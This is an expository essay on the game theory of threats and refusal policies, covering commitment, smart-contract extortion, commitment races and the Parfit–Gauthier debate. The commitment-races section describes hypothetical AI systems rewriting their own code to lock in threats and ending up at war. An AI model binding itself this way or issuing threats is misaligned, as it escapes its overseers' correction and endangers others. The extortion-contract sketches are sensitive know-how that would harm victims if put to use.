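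Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die, but either can frighten the other by dancing on loose gravel, where he might slip. Theories built on this idea treat the final disaster as something leaders don't choose. Pauly and McDermott object that, unless a state has built an automatic retaliation system, someone still has to decide to use nuclear weapons, and that person may be angry, afraid or mistaken.

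They identify three sources of risk. A leader may overreact to an accident. Leaders also differ in self-control and in how well they cope with humiliation or provocation. Finally, people whom a leader doesn't control may act, and the other side may misread their intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and at almost the same time another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Each incident required a decision under great stress, though neither forced a leader to escalate.

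Their argument is mainly about the execution probability. It explains why someone may carry out a threat even when he loses by it, like Selten's kidnapper when a low offer provokes him, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. They also argue that the more a state fears an irrational choice by its opponent, the more leverage the opponent gains. A target that never concedes denies the opponent this leverage but still risks his making the irrational choice.

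Refusal may itself provoke the threatener. If humiliation makes leaders more dangerous, a target that refuses quietly and lets the threatener withdraw without losing face should face a lower e than one that refuses with public contempt. Refusing quietly seems to conflict with the need to make the policy widely known, but a target can reduce this conflict by publicising its policy before anyone threatens it and saying little in public once someone does.

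Good evidence of the target's resolve can correct a threatener who has misjudged it, if he is still weighing his chances. Neither that evidence nor heavier penalties will deter someone who has stopped calculating. Guards, locks and file backups protect the target whatever the threatener's state of mind. Delay may also help, because anger often fades.

### Threateners who haven't heard of the policy or don't believe it

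A calculating threatener who knows nothing about the target's policy treats the target like anyone else in its position. If a fraction p of potential threateners learn of the policy, at least 1 − p stay undeterred, provided that they consider an average target worth threatening. However, someone with Alice's costs who had never heard of Bob would leave him alone if they knew that 70% of people like him refuse. An unknown target can therefore benefit from other people's refusals, and it suffers when others are known to pay.

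Threateners also have to believe the policy once they have heard of it. Let d be the fraction of informed threateners who believe it, and i the fraction of all threateners who would threaten the target whatever they believed. If these traits are independent of one another, the undeterred share is

u = 1 − p × d × (1 − i).

Suppose 90% of potential threateners know of the policy, 80% of those believe it, and 5% of all potential threateners would be undeterred even if they believed it. About 32% are then undeterred. With a demand of 10, a harm of 100 and certain execution, the break-even share is 10%, and the target would need about 95% of potential threateners to know and believe the policy to reach it. If the harm were 1,000, the break-even share would be 1%, which the target couldn't reach even if everyone believed the policy, because 5% would still be undeterred.

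These figures assume that uninformed threateners carry out their threats as reliably as the others, which is unlikely. Someone who wants only money and is unexpectedly refused has nothing to gain by doing the harm, unless he has already bound himself to do it or has a reputation to protect. Suppose that, of 100 potential threateners, 25 are uninformed and carry out one refused threat in ten, while another five are undeterred for other reasons and always carry theirs out. If each threat carried out does a harm of 100, a target who always refuses loses 250 to the uninformed threateners and 500 to the other five. That total of 750 is less than the 1,000 the target would lose by always conceding, even though 30% of the threateners are undeterred.

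It is harder to convince a threatener that a target will never give in than to inform him of the policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that every target has an interest in appearing never to give in, whatever its real policy, so a rational threatener should change his mind only in proportion to the strength of the evidence. An announcement is weak evidence if a target that would give in could make it just as easily. Threateners can also consider the target's past behavior. Sandler and Arce describe a model from 1983 in which terrorists use a government's earlier concessions to estimate what it will concede. After the arms deals of the 1980s, terrorists had reason to doubt an American pledge not to give in, however often officials repeated it.

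Publicity raises p but does little to raise d. To raise d, the target needs proof that it will refuse, such as a long record of refusals or a verifiable penalty for conceding. Building a record can be dangerous, because the target has to refuse people who may carry out their threats. A penalty can provide proof before anyone makes a threat, but only if threateners can see it.

### Commitments that threateners see imperfectly

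Threateners may see such a penalty unclearly or learn of it only from unreliable reports. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in how others observe a commitment can remove the advantage of making it.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain the argument with a game between a leader, who moves first, and a follower. Each chooses S or C. The payoffs, in German marks, are as follows:

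| Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader receives | Follower receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| S | C | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| C | S | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| C | C | 3.20 | 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If she can see that choice, the leader picks S, she does the same, and he receives 4.80. If she can't see it, he picks C, which gives him more whatever she does. She expects that and picks C too, leaving him with 3.20. Committing visibly to S therefore gains him 1.60.

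Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that he has chosen S, she will dismiss a report of C as an error and choose S anyway. But then he can choose C without changing her choice and get 6.40, so he can't reliably choose S in equilibrium. If neither player can randomize, the only equilibrium is for him to choose C and for her to ignore the report.

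van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In Huck and Müller's game, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A follower who receives a report of S believes it. If the report is C, it is equally likely to be an error or a true report of a rare deviation, so she is willing to randomise, and she chooses S about 49% of the time. That is just enough punishment to make the leader indifferent between his two choices. He expects 4.78, almost the full 4.80. Even with 10% noise, the corresponding equilibrium gives him 4.60.

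Theorists still disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one that favours the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied how players might learn or evolve towards an equilibrium and found that almost all the processes they considered allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

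Huck and Müller tested the question on 120 economics students in Berlin, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from seven to 14. In a further session of ten rounds with 10% noise, it rose from three of 11 leaders to nine. Followers mostly believed the report. In the noisy games, they chose C after only 16 of the 212 reports of S. Leaders learned this and committed themselves more often.

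The experiment is good evidence that people don't reason themselves out of believing a fairly reliable signal. But half or more of the leaders facing 10% noise began by giving up their advantage, which is less reassuring for a family that may meet only one kidnapper. The students also risked only a few marks when a follower responded badly, whereas a target that has bound itself to refuse risks the whole threatened harm whenever a threatener wrongly concludes that it isn't bound.

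Bagwell's argument carries over to threats if binding costs the target something. When threateners are so sure the target is bound that they would ignore signs to the contrary, the target can save that cost by not binding itself. Suppose binding costs 1, the demand is 10, the harm is 100, and threateners always carry out a refused threat. A threatener gains 9 from a target that pays and loses 6 to one that refuses, and 1% of the time he is wrong about whether the target is bound. This case also has an equilibrium of the kind van Damme and Hurkens describe, in which the target binds itself more than 99% of the time and a threatener who believes he has seen an unbound target threatens it about one time in nine. The target's expected loss is about 1.1, compared with 10 if it never binds itself.

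That equilibrium disappears once the error rate exceeds about 8%. Above that rate, a bound target would suffer the harm too often for binding to be worthwhile. In Huck and Müller's game, the leader keeps most of his advantage at 10% noise because he loses so little when the follower is mistaken. When the harm is large compared with the demand, the target needs much more reliable evidence of its commitment.

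A threatener may also have to work to find out whether the target is bound. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that, in many standard games, if the follower must give up even a little of her payoff to observe the leader's action, both players get the same equilibrium payoffs as if she couldn't observe it at all. A follower who is certain of what she would see won't give up anything to look, so the leader has no reason to keep his commitment. Commitment regains its value in these games if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that commitment can keep its full value even with rational players, in at least one equilibrium of a contest where the second player can give up some of her payoff for a more or less precise signal.

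A target can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the proof where threateners will see it without looking for it. A law that forbids a public body from paying ransoms, and that the press reports whenever the body refuses one, is easier to notice than a clause in a firm's confidential insurance contract. The proof still has to reach threateners while they can change their plans.

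## Automated and precommitted threats

A kidnapper who learns that a family never pays can still let the hostage go. If he has chained the hostage to a time bomb and left the country, the family's record of refusing makes no difference, because nobody who might respond to it controls the bomb any longer.

### Threats that carry themselves out

With a self-executing threat, the threatener has made all his decisions before the target makes any. The simplest of these threats use a timer. The Jigsaw program kept deleting its victims' files every hour without further action from its author. A doomsday device uses a sensor instead, and retaliates automatically when it detects an attack.

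*Smart contracts* may make such threats easier to build. These are programs that run on a cryptocurrency's network of computers and can hold and pay out money. Juels, Kosba and Shi point out in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016) that no single person or small group can interfere with a contract once it is running, so in some cases a criminal can set one up "and walk away". In their main example, the contract offers a reward for the secret signing key of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities. A thief submits the encrypted key with a mathematical proof that it is genuine, and the contract checks the proof and pays the thief.

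That contract rewards a crime without threatening anyone. A criminal could turn it into a threat by adding a clause that withdraws the reward if the authority pays him before a deadline. The authority could still defend itself by revoking the key, which would make it worthless. In the simplest version of the contract, the authority could even hand in the revoked key and collect the reward itself. Juels and colleagues close that loophole by allowing the contract to be cancelled when the authority revokes the key, which would also be a good outcome for a threatened authority.

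Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, study extortion directly. On the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, participants called validators each deposit 32 ETH, the network's currency, and check transactions. A validator's owner keeps one key offline for withdrawing the deposit and another online for signing. An attacker who steals the signing key can't withdraw the deposit, but he can make the validator break the network's rules, and the network then confiscates part of the deposit.

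In their game, the attacker names a ransom and a deadline and sets up a smart contract. The victim pays the ransom into the contract and signs the validators out of the network. If the validators leave unpunished, the contract passes the ransom to the attacker; otherwise it refunds the victim. The victim doesn't have to trust the attacker, and will pay up to the penalty it avoids, less its transaction costs.

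The contract makes the payment reliable, but it doesn't make the harm certain. At the deadline the attacker still chooses whether to provoke the penalty, and he would rather not if it costs him anything. Bhudia and colleagues think the network's reward for reporting misbehaviour would probably cover his costs, though someone else might report it first. He could also automate the harm. They describe a "trip-switch" that provokes the penalty if the victim tries to leave without paying, which would work because leaving takes at least 27 hours. A contract that punishes non-payment at the deadline would still need an outside service to trigger it, since smart contracts don't start on their own.

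An attacker who earns a little by carrying out the threat may still be deterrable, because he has to steal the key first. If the theft costs him more than the reporting reward, he has no reason to attack victims he knows will refuse. An employee who already has the key doesn't have that cost, so a refusal policy won't deter him if the reward is worth having.

The harm in this case also depends on what other victims do. A validator punished alone loses about 1.1 ETH, but the network adds a penalty proportional to the total deposits of recently punished validators. If attackers triggered the punishment of a sixth of all validators within the same few weeks, each would lose more than half of its 32 ETH. A refusal policy shared by many victims could therefore increase each victim's loss if the attackers carry out their threats anyway.

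### What automation changes

Suppose Alice has to press her button by hand, and would do so one time in ten after a refusal. Bob's expected loss from refusing is then $1,000, the same as her demand. If she instead connects the button to a timer and proves to him that only his payment can stop it, he knows she isn't bluffing, and his expected loss from refusing rises to $10,000. The break-even share falls from 100% to 10%.

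Alice also loses the option of backing down to save the $500 that pressing the button costs, so a smaller chance of refusal is enough to deter her. Calculating threateners should therefore send fewer automated threats to a target known for refusing, but the ones that arrive are much more dangerous.

This protection works only if carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener. A ransomware attacker can do the harm by never sending the key. If pressing the button cost Alice nothing and setting up the threat cost her one cent, she would threaten Bob unless she was at least 99.999% sure he would refuse. Few targets could make a stranger that sure.

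Automation can make conceding safer as well as making refusal more dangerous. A contract that removed the risk that the target pays and suffers the harm anyway would lower the break-even share.

When a threat can't be called off, it matters more when the threatener learns that a target never pays. Suppose a criminal starts 100 irrevocable timers on Monday and learns on Tuesday that 20 of the targets never pay. If he had been threatening them in person, he could have dropped those 20 and saved himself the trouble. Because he can't stop the timers, all 20 suffer the harm. The undeterred share for them is 100%, and nothing they publish after Monday can lower it.

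A threatener who appears to have bound himself might keep a secret way to cancel, so that he can avoid carrying out the threat when doing so would be pointless. A target that refuses should hope that he has one and avoid giving him a reason not to use it, such as public mockery. If he has none, the target's remaining options are to disarm the device, block its trigger or make the thing it threatens worthless.

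Targets can use the same tools, but the advantage goes to whichever side uses them first. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) notes that the contents of smart contracts are public on most blockchains and that contracts can, in principle, reason about each other. A target could publish a contract that forfeits a large deposit if it ever pays a ransom, and threateners could read it before acting. But a threatener could publish first, with a contract that harms the target unless it adopts one particular contract in reply. He would only have to check that the target had copied the required text exactly, which is much easier than predicting how an arbitrary program behaves.

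### Two drivers who have both thrown away the wheel

Game theorists study this kind of contest with a game called *Chicken*. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each pair of payoffs below lists the first driver's result, then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| First driver goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

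A driver who can still steer should go straight only if the other is more than about 95% likely to swerve. If one driver throws away the steering wheel, an opponent who sees this and can still steer will swerve, because the first driver is now certain to go straight. Never swerving corresponds to the never-concede policy. It gains 5 against every opponent who learns of it in time and loses 100 against every opponent who has already thrown away his own wheel.

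In Chicken, if everyone knows that a driver always swerves, opponents go straight and he loses 1 each time. Never swerving does better on average as long as fewer than 5.7% of opponents have committed to going straight before learning that he never swerves. The break-even formula, with a demand of 1 and a harm of 100, would give only 1%. The Chicken threshold is higher because a driver who never swerves also gains 5 when his opponent swerves, whereas a target that deters a threat only keeps what it had.

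Opponents may commit themselves without knowing whom they will meet. Suppose that 4% of drivers never swerve, that nobody can recognise them, and that all the others swerve when they see a committed opponent. Someone who throws away his steering wheel in advance gains 5 in 96% of encounters and loses 100 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.8. If every opponent reasons this way, the drivers who never swerve crash every time. If 5% of drivers never swerved, throwing away the wheel would lose 0.25 on average, and an opponent who worked this out would keep his wheel. Drivers who never swerve but can't be recognised therefore deter such opponents only if there are enough of them.

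### Bargainers who may be unable to back down

Few commitments are as absolute as removing the steering wheel in a game of chicken. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) gives the example of a union leader who can settle for less than he has publicly demanded, but may lose his job if he does. Vincent Crawford modeled such commitments in 1982. In his model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then decides whether to stick to his demand or accept the other's offer.

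Bargaining can break down in this model even when an agreement would be better for both sides. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford also found that every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when high costs of backing down are unlikely. This is counterintuitive, because weak commitments would seem safer than strong ones.

A variant of Chicken shows how it can happen. Each driver may try to jam his own steering, but the attempt works only 4% of the time, and a driver who can still steer always swerves. Each driver does better by trying, whatever the other does, because the chance that both attempts work is so small. So both try, and they crash in about one encounter in 600. On average, each ends up slightly worse off than if neither had tried. If attempts worked 10% of the time, a driver who expected the other to try would leave his own steering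 alone.

The model in Dutta's 2012 dissertation assumes that bargainers lose more the further they back down, and that both know in advance how much each would lose. In the equilibria he studies, they always reach agreement, and the one with more to lose by backing down gets more. If each loses one unit for every unit conceded, either may get anywhere from a third to two thirds of the total. If the first loses four units for every unit conceded and the second still loses one, the first gets between two thirds and five sixths.

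A threatener who demands too much can make a partly committed target refuse to give in. Suppose two bargainers each face a penalty of one point for every percentage point they retreat from their demands, and the second has asked for 50%. If the first asks for 80%, the second holds out, because accepting the remaining 20% would bring a penalty of 30 and leave him worse off than getting nothing. The first gives in, because he would still have 20 after accepting 50% and taking his own penalty of 30. Had the first asked for only 60%, the second would have had 30 left after giving in, so he would have preferred that to no deal.

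Some people are stubborn without having bound themselves. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, add them to a standard bargaining model. Each side has a small chance of being an "irrational type" who makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers can imitate these types. Kodritsch (2012), in *Theory Reading Group*, summarises the result as a war of attrition in which each side either keeps up the imitation or concedes. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely he is to be really stubborn.

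Imitating a stubborn bargainer can be very profitable when only one side might be stubborn. *Reputational bargaining* describes a result by Roger Myerson in which one bargainer has a small probability of being a type who insists on a given share. If both sides are patient, that bargainer gets nearly all of that share in equilibrium, even if he is an ordinary person who could have settled for less. A slight suspicion that a threatener is undeterred may therefore help him a lot, as may a target's reputation for never conceding.

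Dutta explains that when both sides might be stubborn, a bargainer in models of this kind can make his opponent more likely to give in at the outset by asking for less. Suppose one side asks for 55% and the other for 60%, each loses 10% of the value per day of delay, and each has a 1% chance of being truly stubborn. The greedier one then gives in immediately about 40% of the time, or about 64% if the chance of stubbornness is one in 10,000. The modest demand works because it leaves the opponent a larger share to accept, so he loses more by waiting. He will keep waiting only if the modest bargainer is fairly likely to concede soon, so each day without a concession is stronger evidence that the modest bargainer is stubborn.

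The equilibrium in *Bargaining and reputation* (2000) involves delay, but the delay and the waste disappear as stubborn types become very rare. If there are many kinds of stubborn type, the shares then depend on patience, and someone who loses twice as much from waiting as the other side gets half as much. This is less reassuring for a target facing a threat of irreversible harm than for ordinary bargainers, because two people who really are stubborn never settle, however rarely they meet.

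*Terrorism*, a preliminary paper by Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), applies similar reasoning to attacks on governments. In its model, a terrorist is either a fundamentalist, who attacks until the government gives up, or an ordinary type, who loses something with each attack. The government is either tough, and never concedes, or ordinary. Ordinary terrorists sometimes attack to look like fundamentalists. A government that seems tougher suffers a first attack less often, which is the deterrence a never-concede policy aims for. But after a first attack, the government's expected payoff is the same however tough it seemed.

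Selection helps explain why. Suppose ten of 100 groups are fundamentalist and attack regardless. If a government looks soft and half of the other 90 attack, fundamentalists make up 18% of the attackers. If it looks tough and only nine of the 90 attack, they make up 53%. The tougher government faces fewer attackers, but a larger share of them will never stop. When the terrorist is more likely than the government to be committed, the government does as badly on average as if it suffered one attack and then conceded.

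*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) reports laboratory experiments, based on Abreu and Gul's model, in which subjects copied the stubborn behaviour the researchers had introduced. It also found signs that some people accommodate stubborn demands from the start. A threatener in such a population has good reason to act stubborn.

### Races to commit

If the first to commit wins, everyone wants to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can lead to disaster for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how the situation arose. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. Among these agents, whoever commits first can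 largely control what the others do.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each had learned about the other when it committed, not on the time. If one agent commits on Monday and another commits on Friday without having heard about it, neither gains an advantage, and both may be locked into a fight. Each has a reason to commit before learning much about the other, because a coward who learns of a commitment will yield to it. But an agent that commits early also commits before it has thought the matter through.

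Kokotajlo's main example involves two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. Each rewrites itself to punish anyone who tries to bully it, but they define bullying by different mathematical standards of fair division. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When the systems meet years later, they end up at war.

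The two standards can give quite different splits. Suppose there are 100 units to share and the first agent can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the first gets 33 and the second gets 67. If the first has bound itself to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 117. Neither agent set out to extort anything, but each adopted what it saw as a policy of refusing threats and regards the other as the threatener.

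One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may take effect before they are that clever. A second objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself by altering its own code, that such commitments are easier to prove, and that some artificial agents may be hard to retaliate against or may care little about their reputations. He contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but had no way to make herself do it.

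The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't show how strong it is in practice, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is big. An agent can also reduce the risk by studying bargaining in general before it investigates what particular opponents have committed to. That way it learns more about fair agreements without learning the facts that would tempt it to yield. This works better if its opponents show the same restraint.

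### Why the threatener may ignore the policy

Advocates of refusal dispute the claim that whoever commits first wins. They argue that a target can follow the policy that would have been best before it knew anything about the threat. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*. It gives no extra weight to a threat merely because the threatener committed to it early. If refusing is the better policy because it discourages threats, the target refuses, and a threatener who can predict this makes no threat.

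But the threatener can reason in the same way. He can ask which policy would have been best before he knew anything about the target, and conclude that he should threaten everybody and ignore their announcements. Targets who can predict that will pay. Each side wants to be the one that ignores the other. With Alice's and Bob's figures, and assuming she always carries out a refused threat, the possibilities are:

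| | Alice adapts to Bob's policy | Alice commits regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Bob refuses regardless | No threat: both 0 | Harm carried out: Alice −$550, Bob −$10,000 |
| Bob adapts to Alice's commitment | Depends on who commits first | Bob pays: Alice +$950, Bob −$1,000 |

The argument for ignoring threats supports ignoring refusals equally well, so it can't settle by itself whether to refuse. This *symmetry objection* doesn't prove that refusing is a mistake.

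Alice and Bob can both commit themselves blindly, but the stakes here favour Alice. Committing blindly is better for her than making no threat if the chance that Bob refuses regardless is below 63%. Refusing blindly is worthwhile for Bob only if the chance that Alice commits regardless is below 10%. If both are equally unsure about each other, Bob has more reason to give way. A threatener can also choose when and whom to threaten, while a target needs its policy to hold at all times.

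Other differences favour the target. Targets can help one another, since each refusal makes threats less profitable, and they may combine to punish a threatener. A threatener who ignores refusals takes a loss each time he meets one, which is attractive only to someone with little to lose or a great deal to gain. He would also face people who refuse out of pride or upbringing, without calculating. Strangers can also converge more easily on a rule against threats than on a rule about who may threaten whom and for how much.

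How much these considerations matter depends on who is making the threats. Most families would probably pay a ransom, yet kidnapping is uncommon in countries with effective police, so the government's power to punish seems to deter kidnappers there more than any family's resolve does. An attacker who runs automated threats from beyond the reach of the law faces less risk of punishment, and may lose almost nothing when a target refuses.

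### Boulders and imitation boulders

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should swerve. The boulder will follow the same path whatever the driver's policy is, so refusing to swerve deters nothing. This is a problem for a never-concede policy because a committed threatener is like the boulder, in that his behaviour no longer depends on what the target does. But if targets give way to things that can't respond to them, threateners have a reason to make themselves unable to respond, or to send a messenger who has no authority to change the terms.

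Defenders of refusal reply that the target's response should depend on why the boulder is there. A landslide would have happened even if nobody ever swerved, so drivers should get out of its way. If someone pushed the boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, the target should treat it as his threat and refuse. The target should also refuse if the threatener made himself unable to back down because he expected others to give in, since he is still making a threat and collecting the proceeds. Some who hold this view would sometimes concede at random, but rarely enough that the threatener doesn't profit on average.

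Following this reply, the target can ask whether the danger would exist if people in their position never gave way. A lender would still repossess houses, but nobody would attach a ransom note to a bomb. A gang whose members have grown up believing that they must avenge every insult is harder to classify. The belief may have spread because it made neighbours give in, but the member making the threat holds it sincerely and has never calculated its effects. Refusing him might discourage such gangs over generations, but it might also get the target killed right away.

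The target must also answer the question with the evidence it has. A demand for money suggests somebody expects to collect it, and a threat tailored to one victim's fears is unlikely to be an accident. It also helps to know whether someone built the device before or after the target became known for paying. None of this is conclusive, and a threatener will try to hide whatever would give him away.

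Feigned irrationality is the most familiar form of imitation. In Schelling's example, a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Anyone can learn to look unbalanced. Suppose that five threateners are irrational and always carry out a refused threat, while others pretend to be irrational and withdraw when refused. Each demands 10 and threatens a harm of 100. A target that judges each case separately will pay as long as more than 10% of those who seem irrational are genuine, so it keeps paying until there are 45 pretenders. At that point conceding no longer saves the target anything, because it loses 500 whether it pays all 50 threateners or refuses them all and suffers the harm from the five genuine ones.

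A target can do much better with an imperfect test than by treating every threatener alike. Suppose that 15 of 100 potential threateners are natural boulders, meaning that they are undeterred for reasons unrelated to the target's habits, and that paying would satisfy them. The other 85 will imitate them if they expect to profit. An imitator loses 1 by setting up a threat and another 5 by carrying it out, and gains 10 from a concession. The target loses 1,000 if it always concedes and 1,500 if it always refuses. Now suppose it pays only those who pass a test for being natural. The test wrongly fails 5% of natural boulders, and imitators know how often it catches them.

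| Share of imitators the test catches | Target's loss if imitators really bind themselves | Target's loss if imitators only pretend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,893 | 643 |
| 70% | 218 | 473 |
| 95% | 218 | 218 |

If the test catches 70% of imitators, one who really binds himself can expect to lose, so he makes no threat. A pretender risks only what he puts into setting up the threat, so the test has to catch at least 90% of pretenders to deter them. If it catches 50%, both kinds make threats. The pretenders withdraw when refused, but those who have bound themselves carry out their threats, and the target loses far more than it would under either simple policy.

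A target that can recognise most threateners who imitate undeterred ones is therefore right to treat the two groups differently, provided that threateners know, before they act, how well it can tell them apart. If they underestimate this ability, they will commit themselves to their threats anyway, and the target will refuse people who can no longer back down.

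## Whether to keep refusing once deterrence has failed

A target may adopt a never-concede policy for good reasons and still receive a threat that the policy failed to deter. If the demand is trivial and the harm ruinous, it is not obvious that the target should still refuse. In the 1980s, mostly while arguing about nuclear weapons, philosophers asked whether a country that had been right to threaten retaliation would also be right to retaliate after an attack, when doing so could protect nobody. Refusal policies raise the same difficulty, because a target adopts one for its effect on other people and may lose heavily by acting on it.

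### A death over a coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two men on a desert island, each of whom can see how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and has turned himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He hopes to enslave the other man by regularly threatening to explode the bomb. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber says he will blow them both up unless the other man gives him a coconut.

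The man knows that the bomber will carry out the threat. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the man to refuse, although it was rational for him to become someone who would.

The usual reason for holding firm, that giving in invites further threats, doesn't apply here because the man will die if he refuses.

### Gauthier's two views

The philosopher David Gauthier at first held that the man should refuse. In a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form an intention because of its effect on an opponent, it is also rational to act on that intention if deterrence fails. He wrote that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agreed that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Gauthier responded to Parfit's example in a 1986 book, writing "We are unmoved".

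His reasoning is easier to follow with promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first offers to help with the second's harvest if the second helps with his. But the first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has received the help he will gain nothing by returning it. If rational people always do whatever is best for them from that moment on, the second farmer can predict that the first won't keep his word, and each has to harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that a rational person should sometimes act on a plan because having the plan made him better off, even when a particular step does not.

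By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that threats differ from promises. A farmer who returns the help he received is still better off than if he had never promised to, but someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier now held that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves one better off than having made no commitment, so he withdrew his earlier defence of carrying out failed threats. In a reply to Parfit from the same period, he applied this to dispositions, arguing that nobody need stick to one that has plainly failed to make his life go better, so the man on the island may hand over the coconut.

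This revision has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another version of the harvest. The first farmer gets 5 if the two work alone. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of gaining 8 and a 20% chance of gaining nothing, which averages 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But by the revised test he would break the promise in the bad case, where keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if they exchange help and 0 if the first farmer lets him down. With a 20% chance of being let down, the neighbour can expect only 8 from the exchange, so he declines. A target has the same problem if it is known to give in whenever refusing turns out badly.

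Gauthier proposes judging whole policies instead of single commitments. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money by retaliating today and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. For refusals, the result depends on how much the target has gained from its policy so far and can expect to gain later. Suppose the policy spares it 40 past and future demands of 10 each. If it would lose 100 by refusing today, it is still 300 ahead and should refuse. If it would lose 1,000, it ends up 600 behind and should concede.

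Gauthier sets a similar limit on what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. He accepts that a rational person therefore can't sincerely make such threats, even when making one would be the best way to prevent a disaster. If a target has such a limit, a threatener who knows about it can exploit it by demanding the usual 10 and threatening a harm large enough to exceed the limit.

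### Past benefits and a present disaster

Parfit's next version of the story targets the idea that past gains count. Suppose the man would have died earlier if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. His disposition has then lengthened his life, even if it kills him today, so by Gauthier's revised test he should keep the coconut and die.

Suppose the disposition saved him ten years ago and he would live another thirty years if he gave up the coconut. If he refuses, he dies having lived ten years longer than he would have without the disposition, whereas conceding would make it forty. He has already lived the first ten, so handing over the coconut can't take them away. Parfit allows that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal when the commitment was a promise, but he sees little sense in dying for a disposition merely because it was once useful.

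A defender of Gauthier could answer that the forty years were never available. The bomber can see how the man is disposed to act, so a man who would give up the coconut today would not have had the disposition that saved him. That is a good reason for choosing the disposition. But the man has already lived the ten years and has the coconut, and nothing he does today can bring back the earlier danger. The disagreement is about whether he should judge his options as of when he chose the disposition or as of now.

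Parfit then adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. If the man hands over the coconut, he will soon be free, so he no longer needs his disposition to protect him from slavery. Gauthier has to agree that it would now be rational for the man to lose the disposition if he could. Parfit argues that it can't be rational to die by acting on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

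Gauthier could retreat to the view that people should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits them. This would save the man, but it would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. Someone who can break a promise secretly and quickly would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break it.

### If the target had been disposed to yield

A better case for refusing is that the target would have received more threats if it had been disposed to yield at this point. This case doesn't rely on past benefits.

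*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this argument with a story about an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent's actions perfectly. He has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day of its release. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is at least $50 million cheaper than refusing, so an agent that considers only the effects of its present action pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it if he had predicted that the agent would refuse.

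The paper concludes that the agent should be updateless and refuse even with the virus in front of it. It names Gauthier's 1994 work as a forerunner. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops a related approach, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. A different answer would also change the predictions of anyone who had studied the procedure, so in the virus story, when the agent considers refusing, it also supposes that it never received the threat.

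How much this supports refusing depends on how many threateners respond to the target's disposition. Suppose 100 blackmailers could each make the researcher's demand, and all of them would threaten an agent that pays. That agent would lose $10 billion. An agent that refuses would be left alone by some of the blackmailers, but the rest would release the virus anyway.

| Blackmailers who respond to the agent's disposition | Loss from refusing, harm of $150 million each | Loss from refusing, harm of $10 billion each |
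|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | $150 million | $10 billion |
| 50% | $7.5 billion | $500 billion |
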